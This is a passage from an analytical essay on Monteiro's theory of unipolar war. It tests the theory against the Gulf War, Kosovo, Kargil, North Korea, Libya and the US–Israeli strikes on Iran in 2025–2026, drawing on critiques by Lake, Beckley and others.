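Spaniel concludes that weapons inspections can keep the peace even if they don't reveal everything. Inspectors close off the cheapest places to build a bomb, which makes a weapons programme more expensive, so the weak state will accept smaller concessions to forgo one. Up to a point, the weak state benefits too, because it receives concessions instead of fighting a war.

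Such a deal has to be ongoing. The weak state stays unarmed because the concessions keep coming, and the superpower keeps making them because the weak state could otherwise start arming. If disarmament is hard to reverse, the weak state can no longer enforce the deal, and the superpower's commitment problem returns.

Spaniel also denied that imperfect information could explain the Iraq war, because Saddam cooperated with inspectors in the last weeks and Washington ignored it. Debs and Monteiro answered that the inspectors' official reports remained ambiguous. They added that even if Washington had known that Iraq had no programme at the time, doubt about detecting a future one might have been enough to cause war. This answer protects the theory but makes it harder to test. No inspection can remove all doubt about the future, so the explanation would rest mainly on what American officials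 expected to lose in a war and how much they feared an Iraqi bomb.

### Lake's objections

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), the political scientist David Lake accepted the bargaining approach's claim that Iraq's inability to commit to not developing weapons of mass destruction was a fundamental cause of the war. But he argued that information and commitment problems are always present, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq rather than another state. He also thought that both governments had caused their own information failures by deluding themselves, and he called for a theory of war based on how leaders actually think.

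In their 2013 summary, Debs and Monteiro replied that the problems are always present but vary in severity. War becomes more likely as the superpower's information gets worse, and as the expected loss of power grows relative to the cost of a preventive war. The attacks of September 2001 made Washington less tolerant of doubt and reduced officials' trust in their intelligence services. North Korea could have done far more damage to the United States and its allies, so the same fears did not make a war there worthwhile.

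Lake responded on the political science blog Duck of Minerva with a more specific objection. The theory requires uncertainty, but he saw none in Washington, where nearly everyone was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. If so, the model cannot explain why Saddam did not give in when war was almost certain. Lake thought Saddam kept his programmes ambiguous because he also wanted to deter Iran and Iraq's Shia majority.

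Debs and Monteiro disputed the facts. By their account, American officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They considered Saddam's other audiences important but not a cause of the war, because in their theory war could have happened without those audiences.

Debs and Monteiro have the stronger argument on this point, at least in principle. In the worked example, the superpower attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is greater than one in three, so it does not have to be convinced that one exists. But this shows only that a reasonable government could have chosen war, not that the Bush administration reached its estimate reasonably, which Lake disputes.

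Lake's objection about costs is harder to answer. He wrote that the administration judged the war by whether it would remove Saddam from power, and failed to consider what governing Iraq afterwards would cost. In the example, raising the superpower's cost, *c(s)*, from 0.05 to 0.30 makes waiting better than attacking, even if the superpower is certain that the weak state is arming. Underestimating *c(s)* can therefore lead to a war that correct information about the weapons would not have justified. Debs and Monteiro make the decision depend on the expected cost, but they do not explain how officials come to misjudge it.

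The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in Washington Monthly that even if the model is right and the officials reasoned well, whether the war counts as rational depends on the values they assigned to the cost, the danger and the future. A different administration using the same theory might have concluded that it was rational not to invade. Debs and Monteiro concede part of this, writing that the rationalist approach cannot explain where preferences come from, including why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change the balance of power so much.

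## Defending the status quo and the wars it invites

Monteiro expects a superpower that follows defensive dominance to fight often, even though it plans no conquests. Its promise to preserve the status quo draws it into disputes in which it has no claim of its own, and in most regions at least one weak state wants something to change.

Monteiro traces the wars to two doubts a weak state may have about a superpower that defends the status quo. It may doubt that the superpower will remain on the defensive, so it arms itself and risks a preventive war. Or it may doubt that the superpower will defend every detail of the status quo, so it makes a limited change and waits to see what happens. A limited change can lead to war even without a secret weapons programme, if the weak state misjudges what the superpower will tolerate.

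### Testing what the superpower will tolerate

A weak state may change the status quo by taking territory, forming a new alignment or increasing its military strength. Monteiro likens this to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called salami tactics, in which a state takes what it wants in steps too small for anyone to fight over. The weak state keeps its gain if the superpower ignores it, but if the superpower demands a reversal and the weak state refuses, war becomes a real possibility.

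The superpower has reasons to care about even small changes to the status quo, since each one it concedes reduces the benefit of its position and other states are watching. But it cannot contest them all, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will let pass. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Beckley argues that a sole superpower has little at stake in small countries. If he is right, a weak state has more reason to hope that a small grab will go unpunished.

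Invented numbers can illustrate how much a ruler has to misjudge before a war results. Suppose the gain is worth 10 to him, and he would lose 5 in standing by handing it back on demand. The grab is worth trying if he sees more than a one-in-three chance that the superpower will let him keep it. Once the superpower has demanded it back, if a war would leave him 60 worse off, he should hold on only if he sees more than about a 79 per cent chance that the superpower is bluffing.

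A ruler who sees a modest chance that the superpower is bluffing can therefore start a crisis, but he must be nearly sure of a bluff before he will risk war by refusing to back down. The exception is a ruler who would suffer badly from retreating. If he would lose 40 instead of 5 by handing back the gain, a 29 per cent chance of a bluff would be enough to make him refuse. A ruler who foresaw that loss should also have been more reluctant to seize the gain.

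Monteiro gives three reasons why a weak state might refuse the superpower's demands: it misreads the superpower, distrusts what will follow if it gives in, or wants a reputation for toughness. He does not say how much each matters, but they are needed to explain the war. A wrong guess about what the superpower will tolerate explains only why the weak state acted in the first place, not why it then refused to give in.

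### Kuwait, 1990–91

On 2 August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait. Eight years of war with Iran had left Iraq deep in debt, and it accused Kuwait of holding down the price of oil. Monteiro treats the invasion as a case of a weak state testing the limits, though annexing an entire country was a large test.

Some evidence supports Monteiro's view that Saddam expected no American opposition. Eight days before invading Kuwait, Saddam met the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to the transcript that Iraq later released, she told him that Washington had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as his border dispute with Kuwait. Glaspie said afterwards that the Iraqis had cut her warnings against using force. Either way, Saddam had heard no clear threat to go to war over Kuwait.

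The United States had made no clear threat. Monteiro points out that American leaders did not know at first whether they would intervene. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, reportedly persuaded President George H. W. Bush to act, telling him that "aggression must be stopped" because others would otherwise want to get away with it too. This account comes from an interview with Thatcher, who had no reason to play down her part, but her argument is the standard case against giving way to salami tactics.

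In Fearon's account of hidden resolve, a government knows how far it will go, but in the summer of 1990 Washington had not decided whether to defend Kuwait. Even with a spy in the White House, Saddam might still have guessed wrong. A sole superpower may be especially prone to this problem because, without a rival, it has less need to decide in advance which places it will defend.

By January 1991 the position was much clearer, because the United States had assembled a large coalition and the United Nations had authorised force if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by the 15th. The coalition attacked two days after the deadline and drove Iraq out within six weeks. Monteiro's summary, that Iraq misjudged American flexibility "and war ensued", leaves out the five and a half months in which Saddam could have withdrawn.

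Saddam may still have hoped that the United States would shrink from heavy losses. In the Iraqi transcript of his meeting with Glaspie, he told her, "Yours is a society which cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle." If he still believed this in January, he could have expected Washington to back down or to settle after a costly first battle. He may also have feared that if he withdrew, the coalition would keep up its sanctions or find another reason to attack. Retreat would also have meant admitting to his army and neighbours that the invasion had been a mistake. These motives could have operated together, and the outcome of the war does not show which of them did. Only the hope of heavy American losses clearly involves misjudging the United States.

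Iraq's lack of a sponsor mattered at both stages. The Soviet Union had armed Iraq for years, but by 1990 it wanted good relations with the West, and in November it voted for the Security Council resolution authorising force. In February 1991, with the bombing under way, Moscow tried to arrange an Iraqi withdrawal that would avoid a ground war. But it no longer had the will to make the United States hesitate, and Washington went ahead with its ground attack.

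### Kosovo, 1999

In Monteiro's account, Serbian leaders made a similar mistake in 1999, when they misjudged how much violence against Kosovo's Albanians the United States would tolerate. Kosovo was a province of Serbia, but most of its people were ethnic Albanians, and an armed movement there was fighting for independence.

As the violence grew, Western governments presented both sides with a settlement, the Rambouillet accords. It would have restored Kosovo's autonomy and stationed NATO peacekeepers there. A military annex would have given NATO personnel free passage throughout Yugoslavia. Serbia refused, and NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999.

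Monteiro, citing Barry Posen's study of Serbian strategy, notes that Serbia held out partly because it hoped Russia would make NATO stop. Instead, on 6 May Russia backed a plan that combined United Nations peacekeepers with a guarantee of Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, and Serbia accepted a settlement in early June.

Serbia gained something by refusing the terms offered in March. The June settlement placed the foreign force under United Nations authority and confined it to Kosovo, although NATO troops still made up most of it. If both sides could live with these terms in June, they would have been better off agreeing to them in March. A plausible explanation for the delay is that both sides learned from the war. Serbian leaders learned that Russia would not rescue them and that NATO would not split. NATO governments, many of which had expected a short campaign, learned that a few days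 of bombing would not be enough.

Domestic politics is another possible explanation. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had built his career on keeping Kosovo under Serbian control, so he might have lost office if he had given it up without a fight. If so, he was like the ruler in the example who loses 40 by retreating, and who can sensibly refuse even if he thinks the threat is probably real. He had reason to worry, since he lost power in October 2000, sixteen months after the war ended, though the defeat was not the only cause.

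A more basic reason Kosovo is a poor example of small revisions is that Serbia changed no border or alignment and did not shift the distribution of power. It was using violence to keep a province it already held. NATO was the one demanding change, in how Kosovo was governed and who kept order there. Serbia may well have misjudged what the United States would tolerate, but the issue was how a government treats its own citizens, which Monteiro's definition leaves out.

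### Kargil and the busy superpower

Monteiro thinks that wars like these give other recalcitrant minor powers a reason to arm, and a better chance of succeeding if the superpower cannot fight two wars at once. He also thinks they leave the superpower less able to restrain other states, which makes wars between those states more likely.

Monteiro's example is the Kargil War. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed into the Kargil sector of Indian-controlled Kashmir. India fought to push them out. On 4 July, after the bombing of Yugoslavia had ended, President Bill Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, and by 26 July it had done so. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and in 2011 Monteiro called the conflict the only war between major powers since the Cold War. He says it began as his theory would have predicted.

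The evidence for this is weak. Monteiro notes that Pakistan had begun planning such an operation years earlier but, "coincidentally or not", put the plan into motion only after the war over Kosovo had started. The seasons are a simpler explanation for the timing. Indian troops left many of their high posts each winter, and Pakistani soldiers had to occupy them before the Indians returned in spring. Accounts of the operation commonly date the first crossings to the winter of 1998–99. If that is right, the crossings began before NATO started bombing, and the bombing could at most have encouraged Pakistan to carry on.

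It is also unclear what the Kosovo war prevented the United States from doing. Washington was never likely to use aircraft against Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, over a few ridges in Kashmir. Its influence over Pakistan was diplomatic and financial, and Clinton could have used it in May as well as in July. Officials occupied with the Balkans may have paid less attention to South Asia, but distraction is a weaker mechanism than a loss of military capacity.

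Other cases give mixed support. The Gulf War tied down far more American troops than Kosovo did, but no major powers took the opportunity to fight each other. India and Pakistan mobilised against each other again from December 2001, while the United States was fighting in nearby Afghanistan, but did not go to war. Russia's attack on Georgia in August 2008, when American forces were committed in Iraq and Afghanistan, fits better. But the United States would probably not have fought a nuclear-armed Russia over Georgia even if its forces had been free.

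At Kargil, Pakistan seized a small amount of territory and hoped to keep it, but the United States told it to leave. Unlike Saddam, Pakistan's government complied. India was already retaking the heights, and Pakistan needed foreign loans. Pakistan had also claimed that the fighters were Kashmiri militants, so it could withdraw without admitting that its own army was retreating. The retreat still hurt the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, who had agreed to it, and the army overthrew him three months later. Even so, Kargil shows that a demand to reverse a small revision need not lead to war with the superpower, even when complying is dangerous for the ruler.

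### Telling defence from offence

Monteiro uses the Gulf War and Kosovo to show that a superpower defending the status quo still gets into wars. Both examples depend on the United States having been defending it. That is in doubt for Kosovo because, by Taliaferro's account, Monteiro's 2014 book labels US strategy there differently from his 2011 article.

The book's introduction points toward Taliaferro's reading. Monteiro writes there that the Bush and Clinton administrations rejected calls to bring forces home and maintained, and often increased, the American role in Europe. In the chapter that covers the cases, *Conflict in the Post–Cold War Era*, Monteiro (2014) attributes all four American wars to the preponderance of an engaged superpower. The publisher's summary of the chapter does not assign each war to a strategy.

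Neither war is a pure case when set against the three parts of the status quo.

| Part of the status quo | Gulf War, 1991 | Kosovo, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Restored Kuwait's | Left Kosovo formally inside Yugoslavia, though it declared independence in 2008 |
| Alignments | Left American forces stationed in the Middle East after the war | Came twelve days after NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic |
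| Distribution of power | Destroyed much of Iraq's army | Weakened Serbia and took Kosovo out of its control |

The Gulf War is still the clearer case of defence, because its declared aim was to reverse an invasion. But it also changed the region in America's favour, which shows that a superpower can improve on the status quo it set out to restore. Monteiro notes in his introduction that the war left the United States with a sizable direct military presence in the Middle East for the first time.

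Commentators on Kosovo disagreed in much the same way. *American Power and Responsibility in a New Century* (2000), the introduction to a journal symposium on the war, described the United States as "first and foremost a status quo power" whose interests required order. Coral Bell, in *American Ascendancy-And the Pretense of Concert* (The National Interest), thought the war mattered because it forcefully asserted a Western norm with explosive implications for many other sovereign states. An essay published by CIRSD, a policy centre in Belgrade, calls the bombing a demonstration of American primacy.

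The official reasons for the war do not settle whether it defended the status quo. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose analysis opposed the war, listed them as preventing a humanitarian disaster, preserving American credibility and validating NATO's role in Europe after the Cold War. Preserving credibility sounds defensive, but Monteiro's scheme has no place for preventing a humanitarian disaster, and validating NATO's role could mean either preserving an old alliance or giving it a new purpose.

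NATO's expansion is the best argument for calling American policy in Europe offensive, but it does not fit a switch to defence after 2000, a switch Taliaferro also found unexplained. *The NATO Enlargement Consensus and US Foreign Policy* describes consistent support for enlargement as a central feature of American strategy for more than three decades, and the alliance admitted seven more countries in 2004. If enlargement is offensive, the offensive period should continue after 2000, yet the United States fought no war against a European minor power in those years. This suggests that the presence of a defiant state like Serbia mattered more than the strategy.

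The choice of label also affects Monteiro's claim that offensive dominance brings more wars. Europe, the Middle East and East Asia from 1990 to 2005 make up 48 region-years. By the article's labels and dates, the United States pursued offensive dominance for about four of these, all in the Middle East, and fought two wars in that time, in Afghanistan and Iraq. It pursued defensive dominance for the other 44 and also fought two wars, in the Gulf and Kosovo. If American policy in Europe from 1991 to 2000 is labelled offensive instead, there were three wars in 14 region-years of offensive dominance and one in 34 of defensive dominance.

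Offence is more warlike in both counts, by a factor of about eleven in the first and seven in the second. But four wars are very few, and the strategy labels depend partly on them. A scholar who classifies US strategy in the Middle East as offensive partly because the United States overthrew two governments there will find that offence and war occur together. A fair test would classify the strategy from evidence that predates any fighting, such as alliance policy, troop deployments and the government's stated aims, and then count the wars.

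If Kosovo is counted under offensive dominance, defensive dominance led to only one war between the United States and a minor power in those sixteen years, the one over Kuwait. That would support Monteiro's advice but weaken his prediction of frequent wars.

The label may also matter for relations with major powers, which Monteiro expects to arm against offensive dominance if their economies are growing. According to Babilon's *The Small War That Wasn't*, the Kosovo war helped stir up revanchist nationalism in Russia. But resentment alone does not amount to a military build-up, and Russia did not meet Monteiro's condition at the time because its economy had been shrinking for most of the 1990s.

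The difficulty of telling defence from offence supports Monteiro's claim that weak states cannot be sure what a sole superpower intends. In March 1999, the Serbian government saw NATO take in three former Soviet allies, including its neighbour Hungary, and then demand the right to station troops on Serbian territory. Serbian leaders had a few weeks to judge whether American policy was defensive, a question scholars still disagree about after years of study.

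## When a weak state tries to arm itself: North Korea and Iran

A weak state that cannot tell what the superpower intends may seek protection that does not depend on those intentions. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have been the surest protection. In Monteiro's theory, trying to get them is one of the two main routes to war, along with small changes to the status quo.

### How arming leads to war

A state in extreme self-help can improve its army or prepare for guerrilla war, but only a nuclear bomb would make it a major power that the United States could not safely attack. Monteiro gives three reasons for the superpower to prevent this. First, it could no longer threaten to overthrow the state's government, and this loss of leverage would be almost irreversible. Second, the state's neighbours might build weapons of their own, so the superpower would have to spend more on defence or accept a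 smaller lead. Third, other states might follow the defiant state's example and arm against the superpower.

North Korea, which tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, fits the first reason much better than the other two. An American invasion of the country has become very hard to imagine. But twenty years after the test, neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb, and no coalition against the United States has formed around Pyongyang.

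The superpower has these reasons under either form of dominance. Under defensive dominance, it objects because a new bomb would change the distribution of power, which is part of the status quo. Under offensive dominance, it also makes demands, which give the weak state more reason to hurry. Monteiro expects the weak state to resist either way, because fighting would probably bring defeat but conceding would make the loss certain. That comparison leaves out the lives and money lost in a war, so it explains war only when combined with the commitment problems that Fearon described.

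The most dangerous period is between starting a nuclear programme and finishing it, when the weak state has given the superpower a reason to attack but does not yet have the weapon that would deter it. Under the preventive-war inequality, an attack is then worthwhile for the superpower if the power it expects to lose outweighs the losses from the war.

Some states never enter this period. Monteiro wrote in 2011 that Cuba and Venezuela, both hostile to Washington, could not start a nuclear programme without inviting an American strike. If he is right, the programmes that exist mostly belong to governments that thought they could survive the dangerous years, so looking only at those cases probably understates how well the threat of attack deters states from starting one.

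### How North Korea got through

North Korea's nuclear programme dates from the 1960s. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, later found signs that the country had hidden some plutonium, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, military leaders told Clinton in May 1994 that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. That October, the United States instead signed an agreement with North Korea, which froze its plutonium production in return for a promise of fuel oil and help in obtaining two power reactors less suited to making weapons.

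Monteiro argues that North Korea evaded American opposition in the 1990s but took care not to cross the nuclear threshold, then hurried to cross it after the United States turned to offensive dominance in late 2001. In January 2002, President George W. Bush called North Korea, Iran and Iraq an "axis of evil". In October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, while American forces were gathering to invade Iraq. About two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told their American counterparts that they had nuclear weapons. North Korea first tested one in October 2006.

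The order of events fits Monteiro's argument, but North Korea had begun seeking enrichment technology, with Pakistani help, in the late 1990s, when American strategy in East Asia was defensive by his labels. He says it remained defensive after 2001, and the change he credits with alarming Pyongyang took place in the Middle East. North Korea may well have concluded from Iraq that it could be next, but that would mean weak states also react to what the superpower does in other regions. The war in Iraq also occupied a large part of the American army just as North Korea was extracting plutonium from its stored reactor fuel, which supports Monteiro's point about a busy superpower better than Kargil does.

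The usual explanation for why no attack came is that North Korea could retaliate against Seoul. The city is about 50 kilometres from the border, and North Korean guns and rockets could kill many people there before American aircraft destroyed them. Some analysts think popular accounts exaggerate the damage the artillery could do, but even they estimate thousands of deaths. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro says that North Korea was the only recalcitrant minor power to acquire the bomb and points to its ability to hurt South Korea.

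This explanation does not fit his definitions well. He defines a minor power as one that cannot deter the superpower, yet North Korea seems to have deterred a strike for more than a decade with conventional weapons. It would have lost the war, but the United States did not want to accept the damage that winning would involve. For a state trying to arm, the damage it can do in a war may matter more than its chance of avoiding defeat.

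China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961 and fought American troops there in the Korean War. Monteiro doubts that major powers make good protectors, partly because their reach is short, but that matters less for North Korea, which borders China. An American government planning to invade had to consider that China might fight again. China did not want a North Korean bomb, and it hosted negotiations from 2003 and voted for sanctions after the 2006 test. But it feared its neighbour's collapse more, and it kept supplying fuel and food.

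North Korea was therefore not completely in extreme self-help. American planners had to worry about both Seoul and China throughout the dangerous period, so we cannot tell from this case which of them prevented a war.

### Libya and the superpower's promise

Libya, by contrast, announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Monteiro attributes this to the implicit threat of an American attack after the invasion of Iraq. Muammar Gaddafi also wanted to escape sanctions and isolation, which he had been trying to do for years. The United States removed most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

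In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. In March, as his troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French forces began attacking Libya from the air. NATO continued the campaign until October, when rebels captured and killed him.

American leaders had never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, the government that intervened was not the one that had made the deal with him, and the intervention had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. These facts hardly reassure a weak state. A weapons deal settles one dispute but leaves the superpower free to attack over another, whereas a bomb would deter an attack whatever the reason for it. The superpower's commitment problem therefore extends to disputes that neither side foresaw when they made the deal.

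Libya was a long way from a nuclear bomb in 2003, with many of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) still in crates. It might not have had one by 2011 even if Gaddafi had kept trying. North Korea's government still saw the bombing of Libya that year as a warning against giving up its own weapons. Days after the bombing began, its foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to leave the country defenceless. In 2018, when the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea, Pyongyang angrily rejected the idea.

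### Iran below the threshold, 2002–2025

Iran's nuclear programme began in the 1950s, and Monteiro gives several reasons why it revived around the end of the Cold War. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who opposed nuclear weapons, died in 1989 and was succeeded by Ali Khamenei, whom Monteiro describes as pronuclear. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, which had fought Iran for eight years, had been secretly working on a bomb. Monteiro considers the increase in US forces in the region the most important reason, and it is the only one of these that follows from there being a sole superpower.

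In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The American invasion of Iraq the following spring removed Iran's worst local enemy, but it also put American troops on Iran's western border, in addition to those already in Afghanistan to the east. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing weapons in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure.

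Iran resumed enrichment in 2006 and later built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It appears to have stopped designing weapons, which it could not describe as civilian work, and expanded enrichment, which it could. Iran would have had less need for either after 2003 if Iraq had been its only worry, so the expansion gives Monteiro's argument some support. The halt in weapons design suggests that fear of an attack can also restrain a state in the dangerous period, as Debs and Monteiro's model predicts when the superpower can see what the state is doing.

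In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, keep fewer centrifuges and allow much closer inspection. In return, the six powers lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. Monteiro pointed out soon afterwards that Iran had agreed to freeze its programme under explicit threat of American attack.

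The agreement resembled the bargain William Spaniel had recommended, in which a weak state stays unarmed as long as it keeps receiving concessions. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from it and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade.

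| Date | Highest level of enrichment | Stock | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 3.67 per cent | Under 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | All declared sites, with cameras and seals at many of them |
| 13 June 2025 | 60 per cent | About 441 kg at 60 per cent, by the IAEA's estimate | Declared enrichment plants then in operation, but not the workshops that made centrifuges |
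| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None of the bombed sites |

By the IAEA's measure, Iran's June 2025 stock was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence officials still said that year that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran may have hoped that being close to a bomb would bring many of the benefits of having one without provoking an attack. But staying close without building one left it in the dangerous period indefinitely.

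### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, which allow inspectors to account for nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet.

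Israel said it was acting to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and its attacks also killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites, while a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency suggested they had set back Iran's nuclear program by only months. According to Reuters, the campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. It remained unclear what had happened to the enriched uranium, and Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

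On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time together from the first day. They struck well beyond the nuclear programme, hitting officials, commanders and military sites, and killed Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and Arab states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supplies had passed.

The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April. The Week's *Iran, US on the brink of peace deal but hurdles remain* (2026) described the terms under discussion in June, which would reopen the strait, lift the American blockade of Iranian ports and leave the harder nuclear questions for later talks. They agreed on a memorandum that month, but it soon fell apart in a dispute over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Fighting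 resumed in July. At the start of December, the American navy was still blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait.

Kelsey Davenport and Shagheyegh Chris Rostampour write in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) that the war did not destroy Iran's nuclear programme. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency had also seen regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran is believed to store its most highly enriched uranium. Trump has said that bombing Iran was necessary and that he would do it again.

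### Does Iran confirm the theory?

Monteiro predicted in 2011 that Iran would keep pursuing a nuclear capability and that the United States would probably oppose it and, "if necessary, resort to the use of force". He was right, but he gave no date, and many people who had never read his theory expected the same, so a better test of the theory is whether the war came about in the way he describes.

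Iran had no sponsor willing to fight for it. The partnership treaty it signed with Russia in January 2025 contained no promise of mutual defence, unlike Russia's 2024 treaty with North Korea. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June, Russia and China condemned the attack but did little else. Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon but did not have one, and the attackers said they were acting to prevent it from getting one.

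Israel's role is harder to fit into Monteiro's theory. He classes Israel as a major power, so the war of June 2025 began as an attack by a major power on a minor one, and the superpower joined nine days later. In 2011 he had allowed for the possibility that Israel might take preventive action itself. But Israel had reasons to attack that did not depend on the number of great powers. It bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower, and the United States then voted in the Security Council to condemn the raid. The absence of a Soviet Union may have made it easier for the United States to join Israel's attack in 2025, though American relations with Iraq in 1981 were also much better than relations with Iran in 2025.

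Israel also made an American attack less risky. During 2024 it had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences, and in June 2025 it destroyed many of those that remained. Only the United States had bombs heavy enough to threaten Fordow. By the logic of preventive war, a strike looked worthwhile once Israel had reduced the risk. This explains the timing of the attack better than unipolarity does, since the United States had been the sole superpower for more than thirty years.

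The case for Monteiro's mechanism is stronger in 2026, because the United States attacked from the outset. Iran's enemies also knew less than before, since the 2025 strikes had ended inspections at the most important sites. Debs and Monteiro argue that poor information makes preventive war more likely. This may be one reason why a second war followed within nine months, though Washington clearly had aims beyond the nuclear programme. The information problem has persisted. In late November, according to Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*, Trump said that any new American strike would hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, although Washington had seen no real activity there.

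The information model fits the first war less well. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent in full view of inspectors for four years. Under the model, Iran should have held back if the programme was visible and the threat of attack was believable. Iranian leaders may have stopped believing the threat after two decades in which nobody carried it out, or may not have noticed how quickly their defences were failing. Whether Iran would go on to build a weapon remained hidden, and Israel and the United States attacked without waiting to find out.

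Iran's threat to close the strait was its nearest equivalent to North Korea's guns. It failed to deter the February attack, perhaps because Iran had left the strait open in June 2025. When Iran did close it, the costs were large. The Arms Control Association reports that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republican losses in the November midterm elections. Washington seems to have underestimated the costs of war, an error Lake also saw in the decision to invade Iraq.

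Above all, the strikes have made the superpower's promises harder to believe. In December 2026 the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said the United States had attacked Iran three times during earlier negotiations, but that Iran was still willing to talk. Israel's defence minister has accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, without giving details. Iran denies it, but the accusation raises the same problem as Libya's case, because a nuclear settlement would not stop an attack over something else.

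### Beckley's objection

In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Beckley argued that if losing a sponsor drives weak states to seek the bomb, some should have started nuclear programmes after 1991. None had, and every recalcitrant minor power on Monteiro's list had begun its programme during the Cold War. Beckley thinks states seek nuclear weapons mainly because of local threats, which exist however many great powers there are.

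Monteiro replied that most, if not all, of the recalcitrant states (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) already had active programmes when the Cold War ended, so losing their sponsors only gave them more reason to continue. He acknowledged that by 2015 the struggle over such programmes accounted for one major war, the invasion of Iraq, and said he had never meant to show that unipolarity causes more wars than other systems.

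The reply explains how the theory could be right despite this fact, but the fact still does not support the theory. A programme that began before 1991 is not evidence that unipolarity made a state want the bomb. At most, unipolarity might explain why these four continued while others gave up. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, and Argentina and Brazil opened their programmes to each other's inspectors in 1991. None of those three was in a serious confrontation with the United States, which fits Monteiro's argument. But all three were also becoming safer from their neighbours, which fits Beckley's.

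Beckley's claim may also be wrong in one case, Syria. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that Syria had begun building a reactor with North Korean help in 2001, and the IAEA later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria had lost its Soviet sponsor and was hostile to an American ally, much as Monteiro's theory would predict. It also had an old local enemy, Israel, as Beckley's theory would predict. President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the site, partly because his intelligence agencies were not confident that it belonged to a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the building in September 2007, no war followed, and Syria did not rebuild the reactor.

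## Changing other states by force: regime change and the 2003 Iraq War

In most of the cases so far, the weak state acted first by taking territory or starting a weapons programme, and the superpower tried to stop it. Under offensive dominance, the superpower wants to change the status quo and can start the dispute itself.

Monteiro expects such a superpower to conquer territory only rarely, because nationalism makes foreign land hard to hold. Persuasion can change another state's alignment, but he doubts it will usually be enough, so the superpower may turn to force. In both wars he classifies under offensive dominance in the 2011 article, the United States used regime change, removing a government and helping choose the next one.

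Under offensive dominance, weak states still have reason to arm, and the superpower still has reason to attack before they finish. The superpower also makes demands of its own, which a weak government may refuse because it does not expect to survive if it accepts them.

### Why a ruler may refuse a demand he cannot resist

Fearon's bargaining range depends on how much war would harm each side. For a country, that harm includes all the deaths the war causes. A dictator whom the superpower wants to remove may care mostly about whether he will stay in power, or even survive the war.

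Suppose a ruler thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of keeping power if he fights. He will accept any settlement that gives him a better chance. If the superpower only wants him to disarm, such a settlement is easy to find. But he may think that the superpower wants him gone and will find another reason to attack once he has disarmed. If he thinks he has only a 10 per cent chance of keeping power after disarming, he will fight, even though he expects to lose and his country would be better off if he gave in.

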